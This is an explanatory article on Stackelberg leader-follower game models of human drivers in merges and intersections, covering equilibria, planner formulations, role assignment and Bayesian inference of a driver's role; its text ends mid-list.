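# Leader-Follower (Stackelberg) Games as Models of Human Drivers, and What Happens When the Assumed Role Is Wrong

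## The leader-follower game in a merging example

A leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, is a mathematical model of two decision makers in which one chooses first and the other responds. Traffic engineers and roboticists use it to predict what a human driver will do near an automated vehicle, or robot car. The usual example is a merge. A robot car is on a motorway ramp that ends in about a hundred metres, and a human driver is almost level with it in the lane it must enter. One of them has to go first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of the field, that traffic rules forbid a collision during a lane change in congestion but do not tell drivers how to cooperate or compete for a gap.

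### Why predicting first can leave the car stuck

The most direct design for the robot car's software first predicts the path of every nearby car, then plans the robot car's path around those predictions. The plan can't change the predictions, so it doesn't account for drivers making room in response to the robot car. If the software predicts that one driver after another will hold speed, the planner finds no gap and the robot car slows down. In dense traffic, the robot car can reach the end of the ramp and stop there, even if several of those drivers would have eased off had it begun to move over.

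Wang and colleagues say this design treats other drivers as moving obstacles whose motion the robot car cannot influence, and they link it to overcautious driving, deadlock and sometimes danger. They say these problems arise mainly when two cars that both use this design meet. They think the assumption usually holds between a robot car and a human driver, because people react slowly compared with a computer that replans many times a second. That reasoning works for a single planning step, but a merge lasts several seconds, which gives a human driver ample time to notice the robot car and lift off the accelerator.

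### One merge as a table

A game combines the prediction and the plan in one calculation. It has two players, the robot car and the human driver, each with a set of actions and a reward function. A reward function scores a stretch of driving, usually as a weighted sum of speed, comfort, progress and distance from others. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives a typical example for a lane change, with penalties for sudden braking, following too closely and collision risk, and credit for keeping up speed. The table below simplifies this to two actions per player and an invented score for each player in each outcome, with the robot car's score first.

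| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | (4, 2) | (-20, -20) |
| **Robot yields** | (1, 1) | (2, 4) |

Going ahead is the best result for either player. Going second costs a little time. If both hang back, both lose more time, and a crash is far worse than anything else in the table. (In the familiar game of chicken, two drivers who both give way do better than one who gives way alone. Here they do worse, because somebody still has to go.)

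A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the other player does. If the human driver yields, the robot car's best response is to go, which earns 4 instead of 1. If the human driver goes, its best response is to yield, which earns 2 instead of -20. The human driver's scores mirror these, so neither player has a "dominant" action, meaning one that is best whatever the other does. Lin and Tian note that dominant actions are rare in realistic traffic, which is why the robot car cannot choose its plan without some view of the other driver.

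A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Write R(a, b) for the robot car's reward and H(a, b) for the human driver's when the robot car does a and the human driver does b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if R(a\*, b\*) ≥ R(a, b\*) for every a, and H(a\*, b\*) ≥ H(a\*, b) for every b. The merging game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In one, the robot car goes and the human yields; in the other, the robot car yields and the human goes. "Both yield" is not an equilibrium because either player would gain by going, and "both go" is not one because either would gain by yielding.

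The game also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random, going with probability 0.12. Each player then averages 1.12 whether it goes or yields, so neither has a reason to change. This equilibrium is not much use for guiding a robot car on a ramp, because both players yield in about 77% of encounters and crash in about 1.4%, and each does worse than the player who goes second in a pure equilibrium.

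Nash equilibrium therefore tells the planner that one car should go and the other should yield, and leaves open which. Naming a leader closes the gap. The leader is the player who chooses first and counts on the other's response; the follower responds to what the leader does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best choice when the follower will best-respond, together with that response. To find it, work backwards:

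1. For each robot action a, find the human driver's best response, b\*(a), which is the b that makes H(a, b) largest. If the robot car goes, the human driver yields (2 against -20). If the robot car yields, the human driver goes (4 against 1).
2. Choose the a that makes R(a, b\*(a)) largest. Going earns 4 and yielding earns 2, so the robot car goes.

If the human driver is the leader, the same steps give the opposite cell, (2, 4). The rewards are the same, and only the role the model assigns to each driver, leader or follower, has changed.

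The fault in the two-step design is that it uses a fixed forecast b of the human driver's action instead of b\*(a), a reply that depends on the robot car's action. If the forecast is that the human driver goes, the planner compares -20 for going with 2 for yielding, and yields. The leader's calculation is otherwise the same, but it compares 4 for going with 2 for yielding, so the robot car goes.

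The leader in the game need not be driving the car in front, which traffic engineers often call the leading vehicle. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, Yoo and Langari (2020) state explicitly that the model needs an order of play, whatever the order of the cars on the road. In a lane change, they treat the driver who wants to move over as the leader, since that driver starts the chain of decisions.

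### What each player must know

The leader has to know the follower's rewards, or at least the follower's preferred response to each action. This is easy in the table, because almost anyone would rather lose a second or two than crash. It is harder when the gap is wider. Suppose the human driver could hold speed and squeeze past, and scores that outcome at 3 instead of -20. Then the human's best response to "robot goes" is to go as well. A robot car that still assumes -20 will wrongly predict that the human will make room, and will start to move over.

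The follower needs less information than the leader. It can best-respond without knowing the leader's rewards, but it must see the leader's choice in time to act on it. If the human driver cannot tell whether the robot car is merging or drifting in its lane, the two are in effect choosing simultaneously, and the game again has two equilibria and no basis for choosing between them. The leader's choice must also be hard to reverse, because a human driver who suspects that the robot car will brake when challenged has a reason to challenge it.

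The players must also agree on who leads. If both act as leader, each gets -20 in the table, and if both hold back, each gets 1. Nothing on the road indicates who leads, and Wang and colleagues report that researchers have no single way of assigning the roles. Two of the planners they review used different rules for the same driving task.

Real drivers may not know everything this game assumes they know. Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, object to earlier work that gave drivers perfect information, because people in ordinary traffic learn about their surroundings only by sight. Yoo and Langari add that the other driver may be weighing something the first driver cannot take into account, so the move the game prescribes is not guaranteed. Liu, Masoud and Zhu, in *Impact of Sharing Driving Attitude Information*, study this problem directly with five versions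 of a Stackelberg lane change, which differ in what each vehicle knows or assumes about the other's driving attitude.

### Describing drivers and planning for a robot car

Researchers use these games for two purposes. One is to describe how people drive, and a game used this way is tested by whether it reproduces human merges. In Kang and Rakha's model, for example, the merging driver can change lanes, wait for the other car to pass, or overtake it and take the gap ahead, and the driver in the target lane can yield or block. The model correctly predicted about 86% of drivers' choices in recorded freeway merges. But it has no leader, because neither player sees the other's choice before acting. A good fit to recorded merges therefore does not prove that one driver leads and the other follows.

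The other use of the game is inside the robot car's planner. Zhang (2019), a doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, uses a Stackelberg game as the upper layer of a highway controller, with a conventional controller below it. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) presents a Leader-Follower Game Controller for merges in which the car has to find a gap or create one. Planning requires more of the model than description, which only has to match what drivers did. For planning, the model has to predict what a particular driver would do if the robot car pushed in and what they would do if it hung back, even though only one of those will happen.

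A planner can limit the effect of its errors by replanning often. In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the cars' new positions. If the human driver has not slowed as the model predicted, the next plan takes that into account. This helps only while there is still room to brake. It also conflicts somewhat with the leader's role, because the leader's advantage depends on the follower treating the leader's choice as settled, and a car that replans several times a second can still change that choice.

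Replanning does not fix a misspecified model, which is one where no parameter setting matches how the real person behaves. Suppose a planner always treats the human driver as the follower but is unsure how much that driver minds a crash, so it allows any crash score from -5 to -50. With every score in that range, the planner predicts that the driver will yield if the robot goes, so none of them fits a driver who is looking at a phone and keeps going. Watching the driver for longer may change the planner's estimate of the score, but the prediction will still be wrong. By contrast, assuming a score of -20 when the true score is -12 would be an ordinary parameter error, and a harmless one in this table because the driver would yield either way.

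### From markets to merging cars

The game began as a model of firms. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), Heinrich von Stackelberg studied how two sellers behave when each one's profit depends on the other, a problem the French economists Cournot and Bertrand had treated in the nineteenth century. In his leadership model, one firm moves first and the other adjusts. Suppose the price is 4,000 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose at once, each sells about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million. If one leads, it sells 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the follower's best response is to sell 1,000, which earns it 1 million.

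In the market example, once the follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leading firm would rather have sold 1,500, so the Stackelberg solution holds only if the leader cannot change its decision. In the merge, going is the best response to a driver who yields, so leadership only selects one of two outcomes that were already stable. The Stackelberg solution therefore requires weaker assumptions for a merge than for a market, provided that both drivers agree on who leads.

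Traffic research took up games of this sort much later. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, observed that many earlier studies had looked only at how through traffic affects a merging car, although through drivers often give way by moving to the next lane. Kita modelled the two drivers as players in a game with no leader, in which each forecasts the other's action and chooses what is best for himself, and applied the model to videotaped merges. According to Kang and Rakha, the model assumed constant speeds throughout the merge, which is hard to reconcile with how people join a motorway.

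In their 2012 conference paper, *Stackelberg Game Based Model of Highway Driving*, Jehong Yoo and Reza Langari of Texas A&M introduced an order of play by simulating a driver's reasoning as a three-person Stackelberg game. Each driver's disposition changed the outcome. A version for merging followed in October 2013, and later work on self-driving cars cites that version, including *Lane-Merging Strategy for a Self-Driving Car in Dense Traffic*.

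*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) specifies the full merging game, in which the merging driver leads and decides whether to move in or stay on the ramp. Each player's reward is the clear distance ahead, up to a limit, minus a penalty. The penalty for moving in grows as the car behind in the target lane gets closer or approaches faster, and the penalty for staying grows as the end of the ramp draws near. Aggressiveness is a number from 0 to 1, and more aggressive drivers look less far ahead in time and so accept smaller gaps. If the merging driver decides not to merge yet, a parallel game on predicted positions determines whether to speed up or slow down for another gap. The model solves both games again at preset intervals. When the follower has several equally good replies, the leader assumes the one that is worst for the leader.

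In one simulated test, the merging car entered at 70 km/h beside traffic moving at 80 km/h. Aggressive and normal drivers merged ahead of the nearest car, while a cautious one merged behind the car after it. The main-lane cars kept to preset speeds and could not give way, so the test shows how the merging driver's temperament matters but not whether a follower responds. Yoo and Langari then put a car with its own game-playing driver in the main lane. When that driver was very cautious, a merging driver of normal aggressiveness disturbed the car least, and very timid and very aggressive ones both disturbed it more.

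Planners for robot cars began using the game in 2016, when Sadigh and colleagues introduced one that chose the robot car's actions by approximating the human driver's best response to them. Wang and colleagues list several later planners that also model the human driver as a rational follower. They state that this approach assumes that the human driver optimises while treating the robot car's plan as fixed, and that the robot car can work out what the human driver is optimising.

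## How the game turns into a prediction of human driving

The merging table gave each driver two actions. A real planner chooses steering and acceleration many times a second and has to predict the human driver's steering and acceleration too, so the rewards R and H must score whole stretches of driving. Let x be both cars' current positions and speeds, a the robot car's controls over the next few seconds, and b the human driver's controls over the same period. To predict b from the game, the designer has to specify how the human driver chooses it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) notes that some planners treat the two drivers as a team with one cost function. The four constructions below give each driver a separate reward, and they differ mainly in what they assume the human driver knows about the robot car.

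### The human as a perfect follower

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, start from a game in which neither driver knows the other's reward function. They don't try to solve it exactly. Finding its equilibria would take far too long, there may be several of them, and people probably don't solve games while driving anyway. Instead, they suppose that the human driver guesses what the robot car is about to do and picks the best reply. They then make the guess exact, so that the driver replies to the robot car's actual plan. Their reason is that the plan covers a short enough time for a driver to extrapolate it from the car's motion. This leaves one optimisation nested inside another:

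b\*(x, a) = the b that maximises H(x, a, b)

a\* = the a that maximises R(x, a, b\*(x, a))

This is the same backward calculation as in the merging table, now with continuous controls. The robot car carries out the first step of a\*, then plans again. The human driver in this model doesn't need to know the robot car's objective, but must know its plan for the whole planning period and never tries to change it. The model would fail if the driver deliberately worked against the robot car.

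*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, describes the two cars as an underactuated system, meaning the controller directly moves only some of the parts. The robot car steers itself and affects the other car only through b\*. The optimisation produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. In the 2016 work, the robot car merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first.

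With continuous controls the planner cannot try every possible a. It starts from a rough plan and improves it by following the gradient, the direction of change that raises its reward fastest. Because b\* shifts whenever a does, the gradient has two parts:

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂b)(∂b\*/∂a)

The term ∂R/∂a is the effect of changing the robot car's plan while the human driver's stays put. The product after it, often called the influence term, is the effect that arrives through the human driver's reply. The planner can compute ∂b\*/∂a without having a formula for b\*. At a best response H is flat in b, so ∂H/∂b = 0. That has to stay true when a changes slightly, and differentiating it gives

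∂b\*/∂a = −(∂²H/∂b²)⁻¹ (∂²H/∂b∂a)

This works if H is smooth and the best response is a proper peak, away from limits such as full braking.

An invented example with one number per driver shows what the influence term does. Let a be how sharply the robot car cuts in and b how hard the human driver brakes, and suppose the gap is comfortable when b = 2a. The human driver dislikes both braking and a tight gap, so H = −b² − (2a − b)². The robot car is rewarded for cutting in and penalized for a tight gap, so R = 4a − (2a − b)². The human driver's best response is b\* = a, so ∂b\*/∂a = 1. With the influence term, the planner chooses a = 2 and predicts b = 2, which gives R = 4. Without it, the planner repeatedly chooses a while treating the braking as fixed, then updates its prediction of b, until it settles at the Nash equilibrium of a = 1 and b = 1, where R = 3. If the driver doesn't brake at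 all, R is −8 for the plan with a = 2 and 0 for the plan with a = 1.

A gradient also describes only small changes. A driver's best response can jump between braking and squeezing past, and the gradient doesn't show when a jump is near. A search that starts on one side of the jump may never reach the other.

### Learning the driver's rewards from recorded driving

The planner still needs H, the human driver's total reward over the planning period. Sadigh and colleagues write the reward at each moment as a weighted sum of features, w · φ(x, a, b), and add up these rewards to get H. The features are distance from the road edges, distance from the middle of the lane, how far the speed is from the limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the robot car. The researchers choose the features by hand and estimate the weights w from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning, which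 looks for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be a sensible choice.

No set of weights makes a real person's driving exactly optimal. Sadigh and colleagues therefore assume a noisily optimal driver, for whom better-scoring paths are more likely but never certain:

P(b | x, a, w) = exp(H(x, a, b)) / ∫ exp(H(x, a, b′)) db′

The learning algorithm picks the w that gives the recorded driving the highest probability. If the driver can only yield or go, and yielding scores 1 more than going, the formula gives yielding a 73% probability. So if a driver yields in 73% of similar encounters, the algorithm infers a reward difference of 1. For continuous driving, the integral runs over every path the driver could have taken. Programmers usually replace the reward near the recorded path with a quadratic approximation, because the integral then has a closed form.

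The recordings came from one driver on a simulated road, where the automated cars followed precomputed routes and could not react to the driver. The recordings therefore can't show whether the driver would have tried to influence a car that did react, a possibility the perfect-follower model rules out. The weights are also learned from a noisy model, in which the driver is roughly optimal, but the planner drops the noise and uses the single best reply b\*.

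### A long game that guides a short one

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object that this approach treats the human driver as a pure follower, who adapts to the robot car's fixed plan. Older planners did the reverse, taking the human driver's path as fixed and fitting the robot car's plan around it. The pure-follower model also requires the driver to observe the robot car's plan or predict it exactly, which Fisac and colleagues consider hardly realistic except over very short periods.

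One objection is to open-loop play, in which each player commits at the start to a whole sequence of actions and the follower replies to the whole sequence at once. In a feedback game, each player has a rule that gives an action for every situation. Suppose the robot car plans to cut in front of a human driver in three seconds. Under open-loop play, the driver already knows this and may start to brake. Under feedback play, the driver sees only where the cars are and what the robot car is doing at the moment, and can speed up and close the gap before then. The robot car then has to choose again from a worse position. A planner that assumes feedback play accounts for this possibility in advance.

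Fisac and colleagues solve a feedback game that looks five seconds ahead in steps of half a second. The robot car leads within each step, and the human driver responds to its current action. Let s be a simplified description of the two cars, s′ the situation one step later, and a and b the actions for a single step. V(s) is the value to a player of continuing from s, and it is zero once the five seconds are up. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards:

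1. For every s, a and b, compute the human driver's score, Q_H(s, a, b) = r_H(s, a, b) + V_H(s′), where r_H is the reward for this step alone.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities: P(b | s, a) is proportional to exp(Q_H(s, a, b)).
3. Average over what the human driver might do to get the robot car's score, Q_R(s, a) = Σ P(b | s, a) × [r_R(s, a, b) + V_R(s′)], summed over b.
4. Choose the a with the highest Q_R. That score becomes V_R(s), and the human driver's average score for the same a becomes V_H(s).

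The human driver no longer needs to know the robot car's plan several seconds ahead. But V_H depends on what the robot car will do in later situations, so the driver must in effect know the robot car's reward function. The perfect-follower model did not require this. The robot car still has a leader's advantage, but only for half a second at a time.

An accurate description of the two cars takes eight numbers, too many for this calculation. The long game keeps three: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the robot car's position across the road. A more detailed version adds the human driver's position across the road. The result then guides a second planner, which uses realistic vehicle dynamics but looks only half a second ahead, in steps of a tenth of a second. It maximises

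Σ r_R(x_t, a_t, b_t) + V_R(g(x_M))

where x_M is the state at the end of the half second and g converts it into the simplified description. The short planner works out the next bit of driving in detail, and V_R scores how promising the end position is.

In a simulated overtaking test by Fisac and colleagues, the short planner alone accelerated, then braked and stayed behind the human-driven car. With V_R added, the robot car got past. The version that tracked the human driver's lane first drove up close behind to press the driver to move over, and changed lanes itself if that didn't work. Its reward included a preference for being ahead of the human driver. Looking further ahead does not explain the difference, because the short planner still failed when the researchers extended it to two seconds and started it from several different paths. It failed even though the simulation met the planner's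 assumption that the driver knows its plan.

They also left the influence term out of the short planner. When they put it back, the robot car in a difficult merge tried to move over before it had passed the human-driven car, and hit it, as in the invented example above. The "human driver" in these tests was also software, a simple optimiser that correctly predicted the robot car's next half second. The collision shows what the planner does when its assumption fails, but not how often real drivers would fail to make room.

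### The human as leader

The roles can also be swapped, so that the human driver chooses while counting on the robot car's best response:

a\*(x, b) = the a that maximises R(x, a, b)

b\* = the b that maximises H(x, a\*(x, b), b)

This is the standard Stackelberg game from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019), with the human driver as leader. In the merging table, the human driver goes and the robot car yields. In the invented braking example, the robot car's best response keeps the gap equally tight however hard the human driver brakes, so the driver has no reason to brake. The result is b = 0 and a = 0.5. Compared with the game in which the robot car leads, the human driver's score rises from −8 to −1 and the robot car's falls from 4 to 1.

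As leader, the human driver has to know the robot car's rewards, or at least its habits, and trust it to detect the driver's move in time. Few drivers know a robot car's reward function. They are more likely to have a rule of thumb, such as that these cars always brake. The R in the first line then stands for the driver's belief about the robot car, which the planner has to estimate.

The prediction b\* depends on where the cars are but not on a, so the planner only has to find the best reply to a fixed forecast, much as in the design that predicts first and plans afterwards. But the forecast does depend on R, so if engineers make the robot car more cautious and drivers notice, the model predicts that they will drive more aggressively.

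### A follower who cannot see the leader's move

Li and colleagues object that a real follower cannot reply to the leader's action at once, because drivers react with a delay: what one driver does now can only affect what another does at the next time step. They wanted a model of traffic at intersections without signs or signals, for testing automated driving software, and they replaced the best-responding follower with a max-min follower. This driver doesn't know what the leader is about to do, and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. With the human driver as follower and the robot car as leader:

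b_f = the b that maximises the minimum of H(x, a, b) over all a

a_l = the a that maximises R(x, a, b_f)

This drops the assumption that the follower sees the leader's choice, so the leader can no longer steer the follower's reply within a time step. The leader's advantage comes from knowing that the follower is cautious. The follower needs to know only what the leader could do, not what the leader wants.

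*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* applies the same model to merging. A leader is a driver who intends to proceed and expects the other to yield, and a follower is a driver who intends to yield. The terms do not refer to who acts first. Li and colleagues also consider a game in which the leader plays safe and the follower best-responds, which gives the same equations with the labels switched. They chose the version that calls the car with the right of way the leader.

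In the merging table, a human driver who yields gets at least 1, and one who goes might get −20, so a max-min follower yields. The robot car's scores lead to the same choice. A leader expects the other driver to yield and therefore goes. Since each driver acts on their own role without seeing the other's move, all four combinations have a definite outcome:

| Robot car | Human driver | Result | Scores |
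|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Follower | Robot car passes first | (4, 2) |
| Follower | Leader | Human driver passes first | (2, 4) |
| Leader | Leader | Both go and crash | (-20, -20) |
| Follower | Follower | Both yield and stand still | (1, 1) |

If the other car hangs back, a max-min follower waits too, because that car might still move, whereas a best-responding follower would go. The model can therefore reproduce two polite drivers waiting for each other. The table covers only one decision, and real planners repeat the calculation as the cars move. Repetition helps less than it might when both drivers are leaders, because each keeps expecting the other to brake and has little reason to give way until the other car's braking would no longer be enough to prevent a crash.

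A follower does not always yield, however. If the gap is wide enough that squeezing past scores 3 instead of −20, the follower goes, because the worst outcome of going is 3 and the worst outcome of yielding is 1. In Li and colleagues' model, a follower can enter an intersection while the leader is still inside it, provided their paths barely conflict. Leaders also sometimes make room. In the forced-merge model, running off the end of the ramp carries a large penalty, so the merging driver becomes more inclined to move over as the ramp runs out, even if every driver in the target lane is a leader. Those drivers can predict this and slow down for their own safety and comfort.

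Roles also change the rewards in Li and colleagues' model. Each driver prefers to keep a zone around the car clear, and this zone is smaller for leaders than for followers. A driver labelled as leader is therefore less worried about what the other driver will do and more willing to pass close by.

The robot car can still influence a max-min follower, but only with a delay. The follower's action depends on the current positions and speeds, which the robot car's last move helped produce. When the forced-merge planner considers a possible path, it predicts how the human driver would act in each situation along it. Different plans therefore lead to different predictions, even though the human driver never sees the plan.

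### Computing cost and several cars

The perfect-follower model is slow because the planner must re-solve the human driver's problem for every robot plan it considers. The influence term also requires the second derivatives of H, and Fisac and colleagues found that it takes substantially more computation. Their two-second version of the short planner could not run in real time.

The feedback game has a different problem, because the planner must solve it for every situation the cars might get into. If each number describing a situation can take 20 values, three numbers give 8,000 situations and eight give 25.6 billion. Fisac and colleagues used grids of about 74,000 points for the three-number description and 227,000 for the four-number one. They solved the game in advance and stored the values in a table for the car to look up. Other kinds of road and manoeuvre would need their own tables.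 Because the points at each time step don't depend on one another, a parallel computer can update them all at once, and Fisac and colleagues expect cars to eventually be able to do this while driving.

The forced-merge planner considers 162 candidate paths for the merging car, including some in which it starts a lane change and then abandons it, and 81 for each car in the target lane. A single pair of cars therefore has 13,122 combinations. To avoid checking them all repeatedly on the road, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the results of the exact calculation. During training, the network's own choices lead to new situations. The exact calculation provides the right answer for each one, and the situations and answers become new training examples.

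With three cars in the target lane, the four cars have about 86 million possible combinations of paths. Modelling a separate game between the merging car and each of the other three reduces this to 39,366, which is the main reason for handling the cars in pairs. Li and colleagues add that Stackelberg solutions can be hard to compute with more than three players, and that a driver may pay more attention to their own interactions with each neighbour than to the neighbours' interactions with one another.

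In their model, each car scores an action separately against every other car, as leader or follower depending on the pair, and chooses the action whose lowest score is highest. The forced-merge planner instead adds the expected rewards from the pairs, so a large gain against one car can outweigh a loss against another. To compensate, it separately requires that the probabilities of staying safe with each of the m other cars add up to at least m − ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the designer. The chance of staying safe with all of them is then at least 1 − ε, if the predictions behind those probabilities are accurate. With three other cars and ε = 0.05, probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98 just meet the requirement.

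Modelling traffic as a set of two-car games ignores how other cars affect each pair. A driver who would yield to the robot car may be unable to because of the car behind, or may already be yielding to someone else. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a leader's prediction can be wrong for this reason, but think it is usually good enough to settle who goes first. The priorities between pairs can also form a cycle. If four cars reach a four-way intersection together, each has priority over one neighbour and must give way to the other, so no car is first overall. Li and colleagues ran their model in simulation with up to ten cars. They report that an earlier game, in which drivers could only stop or go, ended in deadlock in almost half of its six-car runs.

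### Formulations in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners keep parts of these constructions and learn more of the rest from data. In *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, a review of about 400 publications, mostly from 2019 to May 2026, Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the planner LEAD as a recent example of a merging game. LEAD combines a non-cooperative game with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability model described above, and adjusts its parameters while driving. They treat its results as specific to the scenarios tested. They consider game models in general still sensitive to how designers write the rewards and what designers assume about the limits of human rationality.

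Many other planners in the survey have no explicit game. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several simulated cars learn by trial and error as they drive among one another. Other planners use world models, which are networks trained to predict how a scene will develop. Hu and colleagues consider world models useful for planning because they can predict how another road user might react to a proposed manoeuvre. b\*(x, a) also predicts that reaction, but a world model learns it from training data and has no stated reward or role, so an engineer can't check whether it predicts that a driver will yield because it treats that driver as a follower. The survey concentrates on vehicles that exchange messages, so it is a better guide to how robot cars will coordinate with each other than to how they will predict people. Hu and colleagues warn that policies learned in a simulator may depend on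 how its scripted cars behave, and may fail when other drivers behave differently.

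## How the human's role and rationality are chosen

Swapping the roles in the merging table reverses which car goes first, so a planner has to assign the human driver a role before it can predict the driver's action. It also has to estimate how reliably the driver picks the better action. The robot car can't safely treat a follower who yields every time the same as one who yields three times out of four, even though yielding is the best response for both.

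### Fixing the role in advance

The simplest approach treats the human driver as a follower in every encounter, which is the usual formulation in Lin and Tian's survey. Researchers sometimes keep this assumption even when they know it is wrong. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate a driver's role, but their planner always treats the human as a follower. They acknowledge the modelling error, but say that the planner still produces interesting behaviour and that its imperfection makes it useful for testing a separate safety layer.

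*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves the choice of roles to the engineer, who sets an input called ego_is_leader to 1 or 0. If it is 1, the controller returns the robot car's best choice as leader. If it is 0, the controller works out what the other car would choose as leader and returns the robot car's best response. When several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader's choice is calculated on the assumption that the follower will pick the one best for the leader. Yoo and Langari's merging game uses the opposite convention.

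A fixed role requires no computation, and the engineer always knows which role the planner uses. But one setting can't fit both drivers who make room and drivers who don't.

### Taking the role from the rules of the road

Li and colleagues base the role on right of way. For each pair of cars at an intersection without signs or signals, their model goes through four rules in order and stops at the first one that names a leader:

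1. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one nearer its exit leads.
2. If at least one car is still outside, the one nearer the entrance leads. A car that has already entered has a negative distance, so it leads any car still approaching.
3. If the distances are too close to call and the cars come from adjacent roads, the car on the right leads.
4. If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

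Two distances are "too close to call" if they differ by no more than a threshold δ, which is there because drivers can only judge distances roughly. Suppose δ is 2 metres and two cars approach from opposite directions, 10 and 11 metres from the entrance. One is turning left and the other is turning right into the same road. None of the four rules makes either driver the leader, so both act as followers and drive cautiously.

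The rules depend on the cars' current positions, so a driver can become the leader by speeding up on the approach. They work well in Li and colleagues' simulated traffic, where every car applies the same rules. They are less reliable for a planner that faces a real person, because some drivers ignore right of way. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* adds that the decision to proceed or yield also depends on a driver's style, personality and mood, none of which the robot car can see.

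### Estimating the role from how the driver moves

The forced-merge planner therefore starts with a probability for each role and revises it as the human driver moves. Let x_t be the positions, speeds and headings of both cars at step t, and a_t the robot car's action. For each role σ, the game gives an action b_σ(x) for the human driver. A vehicle model f then calculates where the two cars should be one step later. Real drivers won't match this exactly, so the planner adds a Gaussian (bell-curve) error w with mean zero:

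x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, b_σ(x_{t−1})) + w,  w ~ N(0, W)

The covariance W describes how large an error the designer expects. At each step, the planner does the following for both roles:

1. It computes the prediction error, r_σ = x_t − f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, b_σ(x_{t−1})).
2. It looks up the height of the bell curve at that error, Λ_σ = N(r_σ; 0, W). This is the likelihood of the observed motion if the driver holds role σ.
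3. It updates the probability of the role, P_t(σ) = Λ_σ × Σ π_σk P_{t−1}(k) / c, summed over both roles k.

Here π_σk is the probability that a driver in role k switches to role σ between steps, and c makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The planner then assumes that nobody changes role during a merge, so π is 1 for staying and 0 for switching. What remains is ordinary Bayesian updating:

P_t(leader) = Λ_L P_{t−1}(leader) / [Λ_L P_{t−1}(leader) + Λ_F P_{t−1}(follower)]

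Suppose the human driver can either keep speed or ease off. A leader keeps speed with probability 0.9 and a follower with probability 0.2. The planner initially assigns each role a probability of 0.5. If the driver keeps speed, the probability that the driver is a leader rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If the driver keeps speed at the next step too, it rises to 0.95.

Odds are often easier to work with. Each observation of the driver keeping speed multiplies the odds on "leader" by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so they go from 1 to 4.5 to about 20. The update depends only on this ratio, which depends heavily on W when errors are Gaussian. The designer's guess about how much people's driving varies therefore determines how quickly the planner becomes confident about the driver's role. If the driver's speed exactly matches the leader's prediction, a ratio of 4.5 means that the follower's prediction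 was about 1.73 standard deviations away. Halving the standard deviation raises the ratio for the same observation to 410, which takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.998 in one step. With double the original standard deviation, the probability reaches only 0.59.

The planner uses these probabilities to average its expected reward over the two roles and to reject any path whose probability of staying safe is too low. Suppose the driver eases off, which a leader does with probability 0.1 and a follower with probability 0.8. The probability that the driver is a follower then rises from 0.5 to 0.89. With the scores in the merging table and a max-min follower, going now has an expected reward of 1.33 and waiting has 1.11. But going is safe only if the driver is a follower, so if the designer requires 95% safety, the robot car must keep waiting. If the driver is observed easing off a second time,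 the probability rises to 0.98 and the robot car can go.

The planner runs a separate update for every car it is interacting with. Updating only for the nearest car until it has passed would take less computation, but the estimate for the second driver would start late and the robot car might miss its gap.

The update works poorly when the cars are far apart, because a leader and a follower would then drive in much the same way. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and watching the driver barely changes the planner's estimate of their role. The robot car may have to move towards the gap before the driver's role becomes clear.

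The update also treats the error at each step as independent of the one before, although drivers' errors are correlated over time. A driver who takes a second to notice the robot car keeps the same speed for that whole second, whichever role they will eventually take. A planner that updates ten times a second treats this as ten separate pieces of evidence. Each one multiplies the odds on "leader" by 4.5, so after one second the odds reach about 3.4 million to 1.

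### Roles that change during the encounter

Suppose this driver now notices the robot car and begins to ease off. Each observation of easing off divides the odds on "leader" by eight. With fixed roles, the planner needs eight observations before "follower" becomes the likelier role. If the update instead allows a 2% chance of a switch at every step, the probability of "leader" never gets above about 0.994, so two observations are enough. The drawback is that the planner can never become completely sure of any driver's role.

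Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, use the same 2% figure in what they call the Stackelberg leadership filter. The filter keeps a set of particles, 100 of them in the driving tests, each of which is one guess about the cars' positions and speeds and about which driver leads. At each step:

1. Each particle switches its leader with probability 0.02.
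2. The filter solves a feedback Stackelberg game from each particle's previous state, with that particle's leader.
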